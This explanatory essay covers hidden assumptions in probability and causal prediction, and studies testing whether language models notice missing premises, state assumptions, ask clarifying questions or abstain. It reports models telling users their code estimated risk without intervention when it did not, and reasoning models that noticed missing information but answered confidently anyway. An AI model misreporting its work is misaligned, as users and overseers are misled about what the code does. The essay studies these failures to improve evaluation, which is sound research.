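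Batches complicated the Allies' analysis. According to *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022), the German authorities gave manufacturers blocks of one hundred serial numbers, which the manufacturers didn't fill, so the analysts had to estimate the number of tanks in each block separately. Their statistical estimate for August 1942 was 327 tanks, close to the 342 in German records, while conventional intelligence estimated 1,550. Their estimate for June 1940 was less accurate, at 169 against a true figure of 122, but intelligence had estimated 1,000.

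Uniform sampling can also fail within a single run of numbers. If an army sends its newest tanks to the front, the enemy will mostly capture tanks with high numbers. The highest number seen will then be closer to the true total than the formula assumes, so the estimate will be too high.

### Outcomes that past decisions have changed

Sometimes the right cases are in the data, but someone has already acted on them. Suppose an agency has records on 100 children. It helped 50, of whom 10% later came to harm. Of the other 50, who were comparable but got no help, 40% came to harm. The overall rate of harm is 25%, but to decide whom to help next, the agency needs to know the risk without help, which is 40%. A statistical model trained on all 100 records will underestimate that risk, especially for the kinds of children whom help has protected.

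The 40% estimate assumes that the helped children were comparable to the others. If the agency had helped the children in most danger, and 60% of them would have come to harm without help, the risk without help across all 100 would be 50%. Without any assumption about how the agency chose, the risk could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the helped children would otherwise have come to harm, to 70%, if all of them would have.

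In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether language models notice this problem when they write code to predict risk. They write X for what the agency knows about a person, T for whether the person received the intervention (1 if so, 0 if not), and Y for the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome the person would have had without the intervention. The agency can estimate E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome for people with a given X, directly from the data, but it needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome those same people would have had without the intervention.

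Nobody observes Y(0) for people who received the intervention, so estimating it takes assumptions. One is that a person's recorded outcome is the one that goes with the decision they actually got, and that decisions about other people don't affect it. Another, conditional ignorability, is that among people with the same X, the decision was unrelated to how they would have fared without the intervention. The third, overlap, is that every kind of person who needs a prediction had some chance of going without. Together these give

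E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0],

so it is enough to train on the people who didn't receive the intervention. Another method is to weight each of these people by one over their chance of going without. In the example that chance is 1/2, so each of the 20 harmed children without help counts twice, which makes 40 out of 100.

### Whether language models notice

Asking a model to list the relevant variables doesn't ensure that it considers how the data were collected. Xia, Lu and Eisner (2024), in *Let's Think Var-by-Var*, had a model propose variables and rough probabilities for questions such as the price of an Airbnb in Newark, then fitted a joint distribution to them. The resulting estimates were about as accurate as the model's direct answers. The variables in the Newark example were price, rating, beds and location, none of which specifies whether the price is averaged over listings or over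 booked nights. Averaging over booked nights would give more weight to popular listings.

Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. The models wrote prediction code for three settings: which reports of child mistreatment a hotline should investigate, which patients should enter a program of extra care, and which jobseekers should get training. Each request described the data and included ten sample rows. The prompt had seven versions with different amounts of guidance, and each model answered each version 30 times per dataset, for 9,240 responses in all. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the responses against a rubric, without running the code.

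The table shows the percentage of responses whose code estimated the outcome without the intervention.

| Guidance in the prompt | Child welfare: first six | Child welfare: newer five | Healthcare: first six | Healthcare: newer five | Employment: first six | Employment: newer five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 78 |
| How decisions affect outcomes, and when the agency will use the predictions | 51 | 100 | 57 | 99 | 51 | 99 |
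| The same, with a brief mention of the target | 56 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 79 | 100 |
| The same, with a fuller definition of the target | 68 | 100 | 72 | 99 | 78 | 100 |
| Target in formal notation, with conditional ignorability | 93 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Instruction to train only on untreated cases, with the reason | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Formal target, assumption and procedure together | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

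The newer models can apply the method. In child welfare, a few sentences of ordinary language, including a remark that screening "may have protective effects", raised them from 23% to 100%. Without that prompting, they often failed to apply it, even though they had already been told in the description of the data that investigated families were referred for counseling, home visits and other services.

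The difference between settings is harder to interpret. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because causal inference researchers have studied those data so widely. The healthcare result may also be less serious than it looks. Only about 0.9% of the patients were in the program, so ignoring its effects would change the average prediction very little, though it could matter more for the sickest patients. Ignoring the effects of investigation could change the average more in child welfare, where the hotline had investigated about half the cases. According to estimates from the real county records on which Zhang and Coston based their synthetic data, 25% of children were the subject of another report within six months, but 30% would have been if the hotline had investigated nobody.

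Training on all the records may also not have been a mistake in every response. The task in the prompt without guidance was to build a model of repeat reports that would "inform future screening decisions". The prompt didn't specify whether to predict repeat reports under the hotline's past practice or those that would occur without an investigation. A response that predicts reports under past practice, and says so, has made its assumption explicit.

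Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses acknowledged the problem in prose but didn't fix it in the code, as did 40% in healthcare and 14% in employment. Of those 86 child-welfare responses, 63 said that the code didn't estimate risk without intervention. Together with the 34 responses that fixed the code, this means 97 of 150 either solved the problem or warned the user. The total was 138 of 150 in employment, but only 28 in healthcare. The choice of measure matters a great deal. For example, GPT-6 Astra acknowledged the problem in 28 of its 30 child-welfare responses and fixed it in none, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 fixed it in 24.

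These counts of acknowledgments are less certain than the counts for the code. In a check on the newer models, the grading model's judgments matched one researcher's on whether the code was right in 104 of 105 responses, but on whether the prose acknowledged the problem in only 95.

In some responses, the model claimed to have solved a problem that it hadn't. In one, the code trained on all the child-welfare records, but the model told the user that the scores ranked cases by their risk if the hotline didn't investigate. Among the first six models, such misleading claims rose from 3.8% of responses without guidance to 8.1% with the three plain-language prompts. Among the newer models, they fell from 1.1% to 0.15%. Asking a model whether it has dealt with the problem is not a reliable check either. In 331 of 1,260 follow-ups with the first six models, the model answered "N/A" (its code didn't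 attempt to deal with the problem) when asked for a percentage, but chose a level of confidence when offered verbal categories.

Models also usually left out the assumptions when their code was correct. When the prompt told models to train only on untreated cases, nearly all of them did, but the first six named an assumption behind the method in 2.4% of responses with correct code, and the newer five in 21.1%. The rubric was lenient, since naming any one of the required assumptions was enough. The newer models' rate was 36% in child welfare, 16% in employment and 11% in healthcare. Opus 5.5 produced 29 of the 54 child-welfare responses that named an assumption.

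The newer models named assumptions far more often when the prompt explained the situation and left the choice of method to them. With the shortest plain-language prompt, they named assumptions in 133 of the 139 child-welfare responses that the rubric could score for this (96%). The rates were 63% in healthcare and 58% in employment. Having to choose a method apparently leads a model to explain what the method depends on more often than following an instruction does. Training examples that always dictate the procedure could therefore produce correct code but give the model little practice in stating assumptions.

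Users may not catch the omission. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favor. They recommend that analysts state the target, the assumptions and the training population in the prompt, then check the code to see which records it uses rather than rely on the AI's explanation. They haven't tested whether this advice improves analysts' work.

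### Assumptions without conditions or checks

Naming an assumption helps little if the reader can't tell when it holds or what happens if it fails. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We?*, found this weakness in longer work. They gave language models 97 problems from a Chinese mathematical modeling contest for graduate students. Entrants model a practical task, such as tracking aircraft by radar, then solve the model and test the result. Graders scored each part of a report on seven stages, including the development of assumptions.

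Liu and colleagues then looked at the parts that scored below 8 out of 10 at that stage. The most common fault was an assumption that the model could have tested but didn't. Many reports also left out the conditions under which an assumption holds, or didn't discuss how it affected the results. Openly unrealistic assumptions were rare. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's table and text give different figures. The table puts unchecked assumptions at 67–74% of the low-scoring parts and missing conditions at 56–65%, while the text gives 78–83% and 35–42%. The models, which included o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

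In the tank problem, the answer "Assuming random sampling, there are about 74 tanks" states an assumption, but a reader with four captured tanks may not know whether it applies. A more useful reply would say the estimate is 74 if numbering starts at 1 and every tank was equally likely to be captured. It would also suggest checking whether the four numbers are bunched together or the tanks came from the same factory, and explain that in either case the total can't be worked out from the numbers.

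## Choosing whether to answer, state an assumption, give cases or ask

A model that has found a hidden assumption still has to decide what to do about it. It has five options:

- It can give a plain answer and leave the assumption out.
- It can make the assumption explicit by giving one answer and naming what that answer rests on.
- It can give a conditional answer, with a result for each case or a formula in the unknown quantity.
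- It can ask a clarifying question.
- It can abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer.

As an illustration, suppose a user asks the two-child question about Mr. Smith. The first four responses might look like this:

| Response | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | "1/3." |
| Explicit assumption | "1/3, assuming someone asked Mr. Smith whether he has at least one boy and he said yes." |
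| Conditional answer | "1/3 if someone asked Mr. Smith whether he has at least one boy and he said yes. 1/2 if someone picked one of his children at random and told you it was a boy." |
| Clarifying question | "How do you know that at least one is a boy? Did someone ask Mr. Smith, or did you hear about one child picked at random?" |

The plain answer gives the user no way to notice that 1/3 might not apply. The explicit assumption lets them notice, but a user who heard about a randomly picked child learns only that 1/3 is wrong, not that the answer is 1/2. The conditional answer works for both users. The question also works for both, but only after they reply, and it doesn't help someone who doesn't know how the fact was learned.

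Abstention is a poor choice for the Mr. Smith question. "There isn't enough information to say" is true but leaves out two answers that the model could have worked out. Even the question about a jacket at 20% off with no original price has a useful conditional answer, 80% of the original price. Abstention makes sense when nobody can supply the missing premise and the possible answers are too many or too far apart to be useful. An analyst asked for an army's total number of tanks is in that position if the four captured tanks all came from one batch.

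### When an assumption is worth raising

A model should raise an assumption only if a plausible alternative exists and would change the answer enough to matter to the user. The two-child question usually meets both conditions, because people learn about other people's children in both ways and the difference between 1/3 and 1/2 is large.

Other cases fail one of the two tests. The question about Mr. Jones, whose older child is a girl, has no plausible alternative process. The assumption that boys and girls are equally common has a plausible alternative, but correcting it would barely change the answer.

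Whether a change matters depends on both its size and the user's decision. If the Monty Hall host always shows a goat and offers the switch, a contestant who asks only "Should I switch?" doesn't need to hear about the host's preference between doors, because switching never lowers the chance of winning. But if the host charges a fee to switch, his preference matters, because it can make the odds even, and then any fee is wasted.

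OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a similar but more general rule of thumb that models should communicate uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The words "or should" are important for hidden assumptions, because a user who has never thought about the generating process won't realize that it should affect what they do.

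Often the model can't tell what the user will do with the answer, so it has to weigh how much the answers differ against how much reading a second case adds. In the Mr. Smith question, the answers differ by 17 percentage points and the second case takes only one sentence, so it is worth including.

### What an answer to the question is worth

We can calculate the value of asking when we know the decision. For example, the ticket that pays $1 if Mr. Smith has two boys is worth 40 cents on average if the yes-or-no question and the randomly picked child were equally likely beforehand.

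At a price of 45 cents, a user who knows nothing more should decline, and so gains nothing. Now suppose the user can first find out which process produced the report. With probability 2/5 it was the random pick, so the ticket is worth 50 cents and the user buys it for an expected gain of 5 cents. With probability 3/5 it was the question, so the ticket is worth about 33 cents and the user declines. Learning the process is therefore worth an average of 2/5 × 5 = 2 cents.

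At 60 cents, the ticket costs more than it is worth in either case. The user declines it either way, so learning the process has no value.

| Price | Best choice without asking | Expected gain without asking | Expected gain after learning the process | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | Buy | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0 |
| $0.36 | Buy | $0.04 | $0.056 | $0.016 |
| $0.40 | Either | $0 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
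| $0.45 | Decline | $0 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| $0.60 | Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

For a price c between 1/3 and 1/2, the value is the smaller of two amounts:

3/5 × (c − 1/3) and 2/5 × (1/2 − c).

The first is the average loss the user avoids by not buying after a yes-or-no question. The second is the average profit from buying after a random pick. The value peaks at 40 cents, where the user is least sure what to do, and falls to zero once the price is so low or so high that the answer wouldn't change the user's decision.

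The 2 cents depends on the equal starting weights, but the zero at 60 cents doesn't, because no weighted average of 1/3 and 1/2 can exceed 1/2. A model can therefore reply "No, it's worth 50 cents at most" without asking anything or choosing weights. It does have to rule out stranger reports. For example, if the father mentions a boy only when he has no daughter, the ticket would be worth the full dollar. This is why the rule requires a plausible alternative, not just a possible one.

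The model has to weigh the value of the answer against the delay and the user's effort in replying. Two cents is hardly worth the effort of typing a sentence. If the ticket paid $10,000 and cost $4,500, the same information would be worth $200, or $100 if there were only an even chance that the user knew how the report came about.

A conditional answer can often be as useful as asking a question first, and the user doesn't have to wait for it. A user who reads "At 45 cents, buy only if someone picked the child at random" learns everything they would have learned by answering a question first. Asking is better when there are too many cases to list, when each would need a long answer, or when the model has to act and can act only once.

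### Guessing against asking in a building task

A task of the last kind has an exact threshold. In *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (Whitten, Chen and Baddam, 2026), an agent builds structures from colored blocks on a grid, following written instructions that often omit a color or a number of blocks. The agent may ask one question before it builds. It gains 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for an incorrect one, and loses 5 for asking.

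If the agent guesses, and is right with probability p, its expected score is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

If it asks first and then builds correctly with probability pₐ, its expected score is 20pₐ − 15. If the answer always leads to a correct structure, pₐ is 1 and asking yields 5 points. Guessing has an expected score of 20p − 10, so it does better only if p exceeds 0.75.

The 75% comes from the scoring. A right structure scores 20 points more than a wrong one and asking a question loses 5, so asking improves the expected score only if it raises the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. If the penalty for asking were 1 point, the agent should ask unless it was more than 95% sure. A model trained or tested with one set of penalties may therefore ask too much or too little where mistakes and interruptions do different amounts of harm.

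Whitten and colleagues found that simple rules, such as copying the height of a neighboring stack, supplied a missing number correctly about 65% of the time. Guessing at that rate gives an expected score of 3, so the agent asks. But the wording of the question also matters. The "architect" that answers is another language model, which is given the coordinates of the finished structure but not the instruction. When the agent asked "How many blocks should be in the stack?", the architect couldn't identify the stack, and the error rate was 23%. If each of those errors spoiled the structure, asking would yield 20 × 0.77 − 15, or 0.4 points, which is less than guessing would.

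The agent names the color of the blocks in its question so the architect can find the right stack. If both a color and a number are missing, it asks about the color, because the color is harder to guess. Without questions, the share of correct structures fell from 94.6% to 76.7%.

### Missing a default that people take for granted

Models also make the opposite mistake of overlooking an assumption that nearly any listener would make. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the title question when told to reply in one word. The model also answered that mammoths were still alive in December and that Adolf Hitler ruled Germany on the 7th of December. People who name a month without a year usually mean the most recent one, so the ordinary answer about mammoths is no.

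GPT-4.1 was almost certain that Nazis ruled Germany on December 7, but gave only a 20% probability that they did on December 12. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, so the model may have assumed that the user had left out that year. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model whose reasoning the author could read, interpreted the mammoth question as being about whether mammoths had ever lived through a December. When the author challenged this, it suggested the last December before they became extinct, but it never considered the December just past.

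Stating the assumption doesn't fix such an answer. When the author let GPT-4.1 write a whole sentence about the social status of Black people in Alabama in June, it typically began "In June, during the era of segregation". That makes the period explicit, but the user hadn't asked about it, and the sentence suggests that June was special.

GPT-5, when set to reason very little, was more likely to reply "Unclear" or "Year?". The author considers such replies the best possible in one word. For the mammoth question, though, "No" is better because it is correct for any year a user could sensibly have in mind. The Obama question is less clear-cut, since one commenter read it as being about December 2016, when Obama was still president.

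The post and its comments suggest several possible causes. Standard training rewards a guess over an admission of uncertainty, a demand for a one-word answer resembles an exam question, and much of the training text is undated. The author also used the models without the standing instructions that a chat product adds. One commenter could not reproduce the behavior in Anthropic's app, where those instructions include the date. Supplying the date is easy to try, though a model shouldn't need it to rule out mammoths. These were informal tests of 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Questions of this kind are still good controls, because a model that has learned only to look for gaps will treat "December" as missing information.

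### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of asking a question. A model should first look for the missing information in the context or a trusted source. A trivial question "may be better if stated as an assumption that the user can correct". The model should attempt the request and say what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

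OpenAI illustrates this with examples of good and bad replies:

| Request | Recommended reply |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | List colleges in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant another Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which of three teams the user means, or answer for San Francisco if the model remembers that the user is a fan |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any memories to include |
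| A Python function translated into JavaScript, with only code in the reply | Translate it for Node.js, one of the places where JavaScript can run, and state that in a code comment |
| The purpose of a pill in a blurry photograph | Say that the label is unreadable and ask for the name of the medication |

OpenAI treats asking as a mistake in the Rochester example and guessing without context as a mistake in the similar Giants example, presumably because one Rochester is the more likely meaning, while several of the teams are strong candidates. In the pill example, OpenAI rejects both a confident guess of ibuprofen and the bare reply "I can't answer that". Abstaining avoids a dangerous error but omits the one step that would let the user get an answer.

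OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking discourages needless caveats, but it suits the two-child problem poorly because "1/3" is neither right nor wrong until someone specifies the process. The reply that gives 1/3 for one process and 1/2 for the other makes two definite, correct claims, but a careless grader could mistake it for a hedge.

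OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organized it around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wrote that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz reports that under the new version, a model given an ambiguous request should still cover the possibilities if it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. The revision adds several pages on using a person's history and other context without reading too much into them.

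Mowshowitz also found that guidelines, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, are defaults that context can override. In the 2025 version, the advice on assumptions and questions was a guideline, so a user who has repeatedly asked for bare numbers could get one for the Mr. Smith question too, unless the model judges that the omitted case would change what the user does.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on rules and more on character and judgment. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and lists needless caveats among the failures of an overcautious model. The guidance on interpretation applies to the mammoth example, where GPT-4.1 answered a question that was literally possible but that hardly anyone would ask. The guidance on caveats applies to a reply about Mr. Jones that lists strange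 ways to report an older child's sex. Neither company gives a numerical threshold, so developers who train on such guidance still have to decide how large a change in the answer deserves a mention.

### Whether stated assumptions make answers better

Advice to attempt the task and state the assumption depends on the attempt being useful. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested this with three deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. They started from complete research questions and removed the scope, obscured the technical terms, removed the user's preferences, or did all three. A model judge scored each report on how well it met the needs expressed in the original question. With all three changes, the average score of one agent, DR Tulu, fell from 0.79 to 0.29 on one set of questions.

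Wen and colleagues then compared the reports that stated an assumption with those that gave no sign the agent had noticed a gap. In three of the four conditions, the reports with stated assumptions had lost more quality. An agent can therefore recognize a gap, say so, and still write a report that misses what the user wanted. But the result doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the more serious gaps, while the unnoticed ones were mild enough for a guess to succeed. The comparison also pools three sets of questions, and stated assumptions were much more common in one of them.

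The scoring also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. The judge compared each report with the original question, which the agent never saw. A report that assumed the wrong population or time period would therefore score badly whether or not its first line stated the assumption. Without that line, a user might not notice the error, because citations supported the reports' claims about as often after details were removed from the question as before.

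Covering several cases in a long report helps if the user's own case is among them and gets enough space, but can otherwise make the report worse. One question asked how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. When Wen and colleagues replaced the name with "a fungus", the stated scope of DR Tulu's report became two kinds of system, worm-trapping fungi and the fruiting bodies of a different group. The report's score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. In another question, they replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent". The new report covered the original materials along with others, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

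Each extra case takes a sentence for the Mr. Smith question but could take pages for the fungus question. Searching also could not reveal which species the user had in mind, so it would have been better to ask "Which fungus?" before the first search. Wen and colleagues recommend that agents learn to separate what they can find out by searching from what only the user can tell them.

### Conversations and unattended work

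Stating an assumption works well in a conversation because the user can object before relying on the answer. If a program uses the output, or an agent acts on it overnight, people might not see the assumption until it has had its effect. The model then needs to give a response that will do little harm if no one corrects it.

OpenAI allows clarifying questions only in interactive settings. When a program will read the output, the model should keep to the requested format and proceed despite some ambiguity. The comment about Node.js is a good solution because JavaScript ignores it but a programmer can find it later. Developers can also give the model a way to ask questions. In another OpenAI example, the model may reply only by calling the developer's functions, one of which asks the user for clarification.

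A developer who wants probabilities for a thousand puzzles could similarly add a field for the assumption behind each probability. If the form accepts only one number per puzzle, specifying the generating process in advance would be better than collecting averages like the 0.4 for Mr. Smith.

Agents that act on a guess have to consider whether they can undo the action. In OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user asks for help unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. The preferred reply offers to show the list before unsubscribing, and to archive the emails rather than delete them, so the user can recover any that the agent wrongly assumed were unwanted. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision changed the section on side effects from a rule that nobody could override to one that a user can explicitly override.

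Asking is usually least disruptive before unattended work begins. For a business trip to London, OpenAI recommends that the agent list its assumptions about the flights, the hotel and a $4,000 budget, and get them all confirmed in one reply before it books anything. The agent can start on preliminary work while it waits. OpenAI warns against asking for confirmation of every trivial step, since users may get into the habit of approving requests without reading them.

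## Testing whether models notice missing information

In a paired test, a model gets the same question twice, once with a fact needed to answer it and once without. For example, the complete version might be "A shop takes 20% off an $80 jacket. What does the jacket cost now?" and the other version would leave out "$80". A good model answers $64 to the complete version. It answers the other with "80% of the original price" or asks what the price was.

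The complete versions serve as control questions. Using the same item in both versions keeps the difficulty constant, so if a model does worse without the price, trouble with percentages can't be the reason.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, show how misleading it can be to look at results from only one of two paired versions of a question. They gave eight models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research, each in two versions. One version included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Both offered the option "I abstain from answering".

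ChatGPT Astra abstained about 74% of the time when no answer was right, but it also abstained 63% of the time when the right answer was there. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained when the right answer was there. On average, removing the right answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points. The rise was statistically significant for just two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

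This test removes the correct answer option rather than a premise. A model that doesn't know an obscure Arctic finding can't tell that the right answer is missing, and it may be sensible to abstain whether or not it is. The small rise in abstention is therefore weak evidence about whether models notice missing premises. The scoring problem still applies to any such test, because a model's abstention rate means little until you subtract its rate on the complete questions.

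### Questions that have lost their subject

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 142 factual questions, 78 on general knowledge and 64 on specialist topics, and on shortened versions that left out the subject of the question. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Both versions had the same answer key.

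They tested five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, and Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

| Outcome | Complete question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarifying question or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Errors among the questions answered | 39.1% | 52.0% |

All five models asked or refused on about a third of the shortened questions (31.7% to 35.9%) and answered the rest. They differed more in how much their error rates rose. Gemma 3's went from 41.7% to 60.0%, while Nemotron 3 Super's went only from 40.7% to 43.5%.

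Each error rate covers only the questions that a model chose to answer, so the two rates in the last row describe different sets of questions. Sadi and colleagues therefore also looked at the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions of a question. In 97 of them, the model was right when the question included the subject and wrong when it didn't, while the reverse happened in only 20.

The models answered nearly a third of the shortened questions correctly. Some of these questions still narrowed the possibilities a good deal, and in others the model guessed the right subject. Lucky guesses count as correct, so these figures understate how often the models answered without a sound basis.

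Users could rarely tell which answers were guesses. Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions (5.7%) named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. This count comes from text matching, which may have missed some.

Hedges such as "I think" or "might" did not help much either. Sadi and colleagues measured how useful the hedges were with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly picked wrong answer is more hedged than a randomly picked right one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

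Across both versions of the questions, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If you pick one wrong and one right answer at random, only the wrong one is hedged about 22% of the time, only the right one about 8% of the time, and both or neither the remaining 70%. Counting half of those ties, hedging identifies the wrong answer with a probability of about 0.57. The study used three levels of certainty instead of two, which gives 0.56.

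The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers when the subject was removed and 22.3% when it was included, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer therefore can't use hedges to find the answers that depend on a missing fact.

These models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the study included no proprietary systems. The missing information was also easier to notice than an unstated generating process, because "this chief" refers to nobody.

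### When graders count a question as a mistake

The first scoring of this study was badly wrong. The rubric had a separate category for replies that only asked for clarification or declined to answer, but both raters marked most such replies as incorrect. This shared mistake partly explains why they agreed on 92.5% of the 120 factual replies they both scored.

Sadi and colleagues caught this when they compared the labels with the rubric. With help from an AI assistant, they reviewed 468 replies that contained clarification or refusal language and relabelled 247 of them, including 238 replies to shortened questions.

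The 33.7% in the table represents 239 replies, so all but one of them had originally counted as answers. Without the correction, if all 238 had counted as errors, the error rate on shortened questions would have been about 68% instead of 52%, and the models would have appeared almost never to ask. Training a model on the original labels would have penalized the best replies in the set.

Agreement between raters shows only that they applied the same rule. To check whether the rule was right, a developer can read a sample of replies from each category before calculating anything. For this kind of test, the sample should include every reply that contains a question to the user.

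Fourteen of the complete questions came from a multiple-choice exam and referred to options that the models never saw, as in "Which of the following...". Nine of the twelve apparent false alarms were on these questions, where asking for the options was reasonable. With these questions excluded, the error rate still rose from 34.1% to 48.8% when the subject was missing, so the main finding holds.

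### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

Other tests give credit for a wider range of replies. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some lack a necessary fact, such as "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which omits the dog's weight. Others have a false premise, no known answer or an answer that has changed since training.

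They instruct the model judge to count a response as abstention if it declines to answer, asks a clarifying question, answers each reading of an ambiguous question, or corrects a false premise. A conditional answer such as "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs" could therefore count as abstention. So could a single answer with a prominent caveat, even if the caveat didn't mention the dog's weight. A high score shows that a model expressed some reservation, but not that it identified the missing fact.

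The judge, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, matched human labels 88% of the time. Its input included whether abstention was the desired response to each question, which may have influenced borderline verdicts.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. No model did well on all the tests. The models almost never abstained on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

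Two models trained further to reason step by step, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models their developers had started from. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, where such training raises accuracy. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its answers to complete problems, but its abstention rate on incomplete ones stayed the same or fell.

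All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether six models would abstain when appropriate on 6,069 robot instructions, each paired with an image. The rates ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Within the GPT-5.4 family, size again made little difference, and higher reasoning settings reduced abstention.

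A model that reasons at greater length may still notice that information is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the two steps separately in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. A model judge read the reasoning to see whether the tested model had recognized that information was missing. The researchers then checked whether the final reply said so or asked for more information.

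The open and closed models tested abstained in this sense on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions, though they answered most complete ones correctly. Even after reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognized the missing premise in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%. So in at least 14% of cases, it recognized the problem and answered anyway.

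A developer who looks only at final replies can't tell whether a model missed the gap in a question or noticed it and answered without addressing it. These failures call for different training, so detection and response are worth scoring separately when the model's reasoning is available.

Performance also depends on the kind of premise that is missing. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) introduces a benchmark that damages problems in six ways. Several models scored higher when a number was missing or a relationship no longer had a definite size. Problems with a disrupted qualifier or a cut-back condition remained difficult, and no model did well on all six types.

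Deleting the words "chosen at random" is more like disrupting a qualifier than removing a number, so this result is discouraging for anyone interested in generating processes. A benchmark made mostly of deleted numbers may therefore overstate how well a model finds hidden assumptions.

### Research agents and finance questions

Models were worse at noticing missing information in longer tasks. As we saw earlier, deep research agents wrote much less useful reports when Wen and colleagues removed details from the questions. The researchers also classified each response by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. The table gives the percentages for the questions with the most detail removed.

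| Question set | Agent | Asked | Assumed | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
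| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.4 was the only agent that asked for missing information with any regularity, and it did so mainly when a lot was missing. When the researchers removed only the scope of a question, such as its time period or population, no agent asked in more than 2% of cases. Yet on ResearchQA, that omission lowered the agents' average scores by 0.14 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

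The omissions were realistic. Wen and colleagues based them on 176 cases in which researchers using DR Tulu had added information to a question after an unsatisfactory first report. Missing scope was the most common problem, in 45% of cases. Another model could tell the artificially shortened questions from the ones people had written only 54% to 58% of the time.

The model-assigned labels also seem reliable, since they closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 responses. But they cover only questions with details removed, so they don't show how often the agents would question a complete request.

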